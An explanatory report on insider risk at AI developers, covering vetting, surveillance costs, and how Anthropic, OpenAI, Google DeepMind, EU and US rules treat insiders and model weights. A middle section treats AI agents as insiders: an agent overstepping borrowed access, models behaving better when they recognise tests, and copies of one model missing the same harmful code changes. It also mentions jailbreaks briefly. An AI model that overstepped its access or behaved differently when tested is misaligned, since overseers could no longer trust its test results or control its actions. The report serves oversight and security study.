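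Vetting can fail if an applicant for a remote job uses somebody else's identity, because the records may be genuine and clean but describe another person. An employer can reduce this risk by checking documents in person and confirming that the employee who starts work is the applicant it interviewed.

A foreign state can also recruit an employee long after the company has vetted them. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, report that most known insiders turned against their organisations after joining and that deliberate infiltration is less common. They consider insiders who work for a capable outside power, such as a hostile state, the most dangerous. A single check before hiring would miss most known insiders, although skilled infiltrators may be underrepresented among them.

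Another approach is to make developers report on the risk regularly. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., April 2026) sets out what regulators should learn about insiders with access to unreleased models. These models may be more capable than any the public can use. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to Mythos Preview for about six weeks before the company announced it. Some employees can also use versions without the usual safety filters.

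Delaney and colleagues organise the evidence by means, motive and opportunity:

- **Means** covers how much more harm an insider could do with the internal model than with a public one.
- **Motive** covers background checks, breaches of security rules, and how many people the company has flagged as a concern.
- **Opportunity** covers how many people can use the model, retrain it or copy its weights, and how the company monitors them.

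Evidence about employees' motives is easy to misread. Delaney and colleagues treat a low number of flagged employees as reassuring if vetting is thorough, but a company with cursory vetting will also flag few people. The number of people who can copy the model's weights is harder to misinterpret. If it rises from 40 to 400 between one quarter and the next, the opportunity for theft has grown, whatever those people's motives.

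Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers send the details of their insider monitoring to regulators in a confidential annex, because a malicious insider could use them to avoid detection. This is sensible, but it prevents outside researchers from checking the developers' claims. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that the reports' usefulness would then depend on how well the regulator can judge them.

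### AI agents as insiders

Priya's agent could replace the company's chatbot because it had Tom's key. In that respect it resembled an employee with too much access, and some researchers argue that security teams should treat AI agents as insiders.

Martin and Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and say the definition also works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, derives a similar definition from US government policy. Under that definition, an insider has authorised access and takes actions that can damage national security, intentionally or not. Both papers' definitions require trusted access and potential harm, and both can cover an agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake.

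Pistillo and colleagues point out that many US rules on insiders refer only to "a person" or "personnel", so programmes based on those rules may not cover AI. They address government agencies that use models, but an AI developer could have a similar gap if its security team monitors employees' accounts and leaves AI agents to researchers.

Martin and Mercer look for equivalents to the measures that organisations use for people. The table follows their comparison.

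| For a person | Nearest equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| CV and references | The developer's description of the model and its test results |
| Criminal record | None yet, though a public body could record past misconduct |
| Known associates | The data used to train the model |
| Monitoring at work | Monitoring of the agent's actions |
| Fear of punishment | None; deterrence has to target people who might manipulate the agent |

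Pistillo and colleagues propose testing each model in the setting where it will work, including tests that try to provoke it into misusing its access. They also want continuous monitoring that can block harmful actions, and controls that limit the damage if testing and monitoring both fail.

Some researchers call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. This goes too far, because the same researchers caution that misbehaviour in artificial tests does not show how a model will act in real use. AI agents also differ from people in ways that affect which defences work.

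Colleagues can judge an employee of ten years by her past conduct, but a new version of an AI agent has no record in the job, and an upgrade can suddenly change its behaviour. However, a developer can run thousands of tests on a model before giving it access, far more than a job applicant would accept. Those tests are less informative if the model can recognise them and behave better than usual.

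Copies of a model also tend to act alike, a difference that neither paper discusses. If two human reviewers each miss one harmful code change in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss about one in a hundred. Two copies of the same model may miss the same changes, in which case the pair still misses nearly one in ten. A company that replaces two human approvers with two copies of one agent has therefore lost much of the protection of two-person approval. Having models from different suppliers check each other, as Martin and Mercer suggest, would help, as would keeping a person as one of the approvers.

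The similarity between copies of a model also helps the developer, because if a test reveals a dangerous habit in one copy, the developer knows to look for it in all the others. Finding one dishonest engineer, by contrast, gives little reason to suspect her colleagues.

An AI agent is also easier to restrict than an employee. A company can record everything the agent does and withdraw its access every evening, whereas employees treated this way might feel insulted or look for another job.

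### What screening costs

People mind being watched, and most of the people a company watches have done nothing wrong. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, 5 of whom are malicious. Its detection system catches 90% of malicious employees and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. On average, it will flag 4 or 5 malicious employees and about 50 innocent ones. Only about one in 12 flagged employees is malicious, even though the system sounds accurate. The system also has a 41% chance of missing at least one of the five malicious employees.

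These invented numbers probably overstate the system's accuracy. Martin and Mercer write that specialists still struggle to find reliable signs that somebody is becoming an insider threat, and that traits such as narcissism are linked to only a slightly higher risk. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would still leave about five innocent people under suspicion, and a system that flags fewer people would usually miss more of the guilty.

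When a monitoring system flags an employee, the company should discreetly check specific evidence, such as recent downloads, before suspending anyone. The investigator should look at evidence the system did not use, or she may repeat any mistake it made. A false accusation can end a career even if the company later withdraws it, particularly in a field where a few employers hire from one another.

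Nationality is a poor basis for screening employees, even though some states do recruit their citizens abroad. Suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 employees come from one such country, and that 3 of the 5 malicious employees are among them. The rate in this group is six times the rate among everyone else, yet 997 of its members are innocent. A company that screened only this group would put those 997 people under suspicion and miss the other two malicious employees. It could also lose researchers it needs, and employees who feel distrusted may be less willing to report an approach from a foreign service.

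Trust helps security. Colleagues often notice odd behaviour before software detects it, but they may not report it if they expect a clumsy investigation of someone who is only going through a divorce. An engineer who accidentally publishes a key will also report it sooner if she expects help rather than an interrogation.

Surveillance can also deter whistleblowers. An employee who copies documents to show a regulator that the company skipped a safety test may trigger the same alert as a thief. The current and former insiders who described OpenAI's security lapses to Reuters did so anonymously, and they might have stayed silent if they had expected the company to search their messages. The company can lose useful warnings this way. A reporting channel that the security team and senior executives cannot monitor would reduce the problem.

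Least privilege and two-person approval avoid many of these drawbacks because they apply to everyone, without singling anyone out as a suspect. But they slow work down and do not stop someone like Ding, who took documents he needed for his job. To reduce that risk, a company could closely monitor only the few people who can copy weights or alter training data, and tell them about the monitoring before they accept the role. If 50 people have such access, a system with a 1% false-alarm rate will wrongly flag, on average, about one person every two rounds of checks.

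## What laws and company policies require on insiders and borrowed code

The rules on AI developers' security mostly protect model weights, and they bind companies rather than individual employees. Developers wrote the first rules themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers with published policies on severe risks. All the policies except that of Naver, a South Korean company, cover the security of weights.

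A typical company policy lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The company tests its models for those abilities and tightens security once a model has them. The policy sets no special requirements for a research tool full of copied code unless the tool could expose a dangerous model.

### Anthropic's change of May 2025

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Until 2026, the policy grouped protections for increasingly dangerous models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 covered, among others, models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. At this level, Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

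Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, effective 14 May 2025, narrowed the group of insiders that the standard covered. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic (2026) calls this "a minor revision" in its history of the policy. Eight days after the change, the company activated ASL-3 protections for the first time, for Claude Opus 4.

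Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill, as someone who has permanent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Under this definition, a new graduate who can request an hour's access counts as sophisticated, while a skilled thief without such access counts as a "basic" risk. The standard didn't cover sophisticated insiders, so it left out the employees best placed to copy the weights. It also doesn't say whether a cloud supplier's staff count as insiders, though it required Anthropic to document how models on a supplier's machines would meet the standard.

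Anthropic said its main worry about weapons was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to result from a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, than from theft. It added that the few employees who could steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. This second argument is weaker, because one employee who publishes the weights can give everyone a copy without safeguards. Although Anthropic can fix a jailbreak, it can't recall published weights.

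Employees covered by the exclusion could still face controls. In October 2024, Anthropic had published non-binding plans for ASL-3. Engineers would lose permanent access to weights and need a written reason, a colleague's approval and a physical security device to get temporary access. Anthropic also planned to plant fake model weights as bait for intruders and to search its offices regularly for surveillance equipment. Such searches seem less excessive since OpenAI found a recorder behind a conference-room television. The 2025 change removed the requirement that such controls be good enough to stop someone with access to the weights.

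Version 2.2 required Anthropic to ensure that "only trusted code and hardware is used" to develop models. The company expected to keep an inventory of its software and check that nobody had tampered with files. The 2024 plans added scans of all incoming packages. A scan might catch a malicious release of LiteLLM, but it would probably miss a file that an engineer pastes into a research tool.

To show that it met the standard, Anthropic had to plan independent tests by expert hackers and audits of a sample of its controls. The results went to its management. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decided whether the protections were enough.

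### Anthropic's policy since 2026

Early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

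Anthropic's policy again covers the insiders excluded in 2025, but mostly in its recommendations, which are much stricter on insiders than ASL-3 was. Once AI systems can automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to argue convincingly that its systems would not significantly help even "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" to cause a catastrophe. The controls should also restrain the chief executive. But Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because a careful developer that paused alone might fall behind careless ones.

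The Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) lists public goals that Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments. The company plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and to keep central records of all critical development work, which AI would search for "concerning behavior by insiders", including AI agents. The target date is 1 January 2027. By 1 July 2027, Anthropic also aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements. It describes security as a matter of the weakest link, so the improvements it doesn't complete could be the important ones.

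Anthropic changed the roadmap on 19 October 2026. It reported that it had built a prototype of its main research work under extreme security, mostly to measure how much this would reduce productivity. It had done less on the physical controls that such an environment would need. It has begun to introduce some of the controls into its real systems, and it added goals for the physical security of its data centres.

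Version 3.4 covers third-party code only briefly. Anthropic recommends precautions such as "centralized controls on third-party applications and software updates" against opportunistic theft of weights, and expects to meet this recommendation itself. Such a control could have stopped LiteLLM's pipeline from automatically installing the malicious version of Trivy.

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its policy requires an outside review of a report only if the report covers highly capable models and omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for a review. About once a year, an outside firm also checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. This check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the firm could confirm that a report appeared on time without testing whether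 an engineer can copy the model weights.

In July, Anthropic applied least privilege to its Risk Reports. It used to share the full text with all staff who had regular clearance, but now guarantees access only for at least 200 employees. The change reduces the number of people who can leak the sensitive parts, but also the number who can notice problems in them. Employees can still report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one of the executives who receive these reports does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

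The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". A forum post, *responsible scaling policy v3*, replies in effect that the old version was less binding than it looked, because Anthropic could always revise it. In May 2025, Anthropic revised a security standard shortly before first having to meet it. This supports both views, because it shows that Anthropic could change the old version and gives a reason to want commitments that a company can't revise alone.

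### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, sets two capability thresholds. A model with a "High" capability could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must have "appropriate security controls" in place while developing it, according to the text quoted by METR. A model with a "Critical" capability could create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development even if it never plans to release the model.

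What the policy requires depends almost entirely on the word "appropriate". An appendix gives examples of suitable controls, including least privilege, supply-chain security and independent audits, but OpenAI decides which ones a particular model needs. An employee who complained that too many colleagues could read the monorepo would have struggled to identify a specific rule that the company had broken.

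OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, many of which dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company could use the rewrite to define "appropriate" more precisely.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) sets "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm" without protective measures. For each capability, the framework recommends a security level from RAND's five-level scale, which runs from protection against amateur attackers to protection against the most capable state operations. This is more specific than OpenAI's wording because RAND describes the protections for each level, which an outsider could compare with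 what Google does. The security levels are still recommendations, and Google can change them.

### The European Union

In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can sign it to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must still comply with the Act and demonstrate this in another way.

The code's security measures apply to the most capable models. A developer must name the kinds of attacker it intends to stop, which must include insiders. A company could not follow the code if it excluded employees with access to the weights, as Anthropic did for ASL-3. The listed measures include background checks on people who could reach unreleased weights, training in recognising and reporting insider threats, and checks for tampering with training data. A developer may use different measures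 if they achieve the same objective.

These measures mainly protect the weights. A copied file matters under the code if it could give someone access to them, and probably doesn't matter otherwise. The code protects algorithmic insights less.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can request documents and information, evaluate a model and require changes. A request could cover who has access to the weights, how the company vets those people, or when it last reviewed their permissions. The Commission can ask even if no theft has occurred. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can also fine a developer for giving a misleading answer to a request.

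### California, New York, Illinois and the White House

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" (quoted by METR) and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders.

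SB 53 leaves the details to the developer but makes the developer's promises binding. A company that promises to revoke leaked keys within a day and takes a week has broken the law, but a court might well excuse the same delay if the company had only promised to act "promptly". The law therefore gives companies a reason to make vague promises. It also doesn't necessarily bind a company to its best-known policy. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy isn't automatically a breach of the law.

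California's attorney general enforces SB 53 and can seek up to $1 million for each violation, while the highest European fine for a company with annual turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million. SB 53 requires companies to report stolen weights to the state only if the theft leads to death or injury, so an employee who copied the weights and took them to a competitor might never appear in a report. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which could help people like those who described OpenAI's lapses anonymously.

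New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeated violations. GovAI notes that company frameworks were a foundation for both state laws and the EU's AI Act.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. If auditors check only whether a company follows its own published framework, they won't catch safeguards that the framework leaves out. For example, a company that never promised to restrict access to its code could pass.

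The White House accord of September 2026 also involves outside auditors and internal controls at the companies. It is voluntary, so a company that falls short faces embarrassment but no legal penalty under the accord.

### Two ordinary situations

Suppose Priya copies the old message-handling file from vLLM into a research tool, without knowing that it unpickles whatever it receives. Tom spends an afternoon in the monorepo reading about projects unrelated to his job. His account lets him open them, and he copies nothing.

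| Rule | Priya copies the vulnerable file | Tom reads unrelated projects |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, version 2.2 | Possible breach by the company if it doesn't check software used to develop models | No breach, since the standard concerns theft of weights |
| OpenAI's framework, version 2 | Depends on what is "appropriate" | Depends on what is "appropriate" |
| EU Code of Practice | Possible breach if the file exposes weights | Probably none, unless he can also reach weights |
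| California's SB 53 | Breach only if the company skipped a check it had promised | Breach only if the company had promised to restrict access |
| White House accord | No legal breach | No legal breach |

Neither employee has personally broken any of these rules, and in most versions of the story their companies haven't either. Priya's company could be an exception if her tool runs on a machine that holds unreleased weights and accepts connections from the internet. A stranger might then be able to copy the weights, and the company would have trouble arguing that its protection was adequate under the European code. If the tool runs on an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it, using the same file breaks none of the rules.

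Voluntary guidance fits both situations better. NIST's SP 800-218A recommends that developers verify the components they acquire, which can include a copied file. The Frontier Model Forum recommends least privilege, and Tom's access clearly exceeds what his job needs. It also recommends labelling sensitive information and recording what users do, so that a company could at least see what Tom had opened.

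Tom may still have broken his employer's rules, if the company has told staff to stay out of other teams' work. If he copied the files for a competitor, trade-secret law would apply to him personally, as it did to Ding at Google. But Ding was prosecuted after he had taken the files, whereas a limit on Tom's access would apply beforehand. None of the laws described here clearly requires a company to set such a limit on ordinary research code.

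### Flexible standards or specific ones

Anthropic argues that a fixed list of controls for future models is "overly rigid", and prefers to require a convincing argument that the risk is low. Attack methods change faster than laws. After LiteLLM was first compromised in March 2026, a regulator might reasonably have required every package to carry a valid signature, but the malicious release in October had one. A company subject to such a rule might have focused on signatures and neglected the waiting period that would have helped.

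Fixed rules can also lead teams to spend time on the wrong work. Anthropic's first policy required tests of its models' capabilities every three months. The company found that the schedule forced teams to test often instead of improving their tests, so it extended the interval to six months.

The same episode shows that a specific rule makes a breach easier to identify. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had completed one round of tests three days late. It could tell because the policy set a numerical deadline. A requirement for a "strong argument" has no comparable deadline, and a company that writes the argument, judges it and may revise the standard will seldom conclude that it has broken the rule. Most of the failures at OpenAI, Irregular and LiteLLM were familiar problems that called for simple steps, such as cancelling a key or testing whether a sandbox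 could reach the internet.

Specific rules seem clearly better for weaknesses like these. They could require a developer to revoke a published key within a day, test a sandbox's isolation before every hacking evaluation, and keep pickle out of services that accept network messages. An auditor can check compliance with each rule by examining a sample of records or machines, and the rules are unlikely to need changing next year. Flexible standards make more sense for questions where nobody yet knows what works, such as when an AI agent may approve another agent's code.

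Either kind of rule needs a checker who can report bad news without risking their income. Anthropic says that the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue. This condition is sensible, but it rules out some of the people who know these systems best. Testing firms such as Irregular have inside knowledge of several developers' evaluations, but those developers are also their customers.
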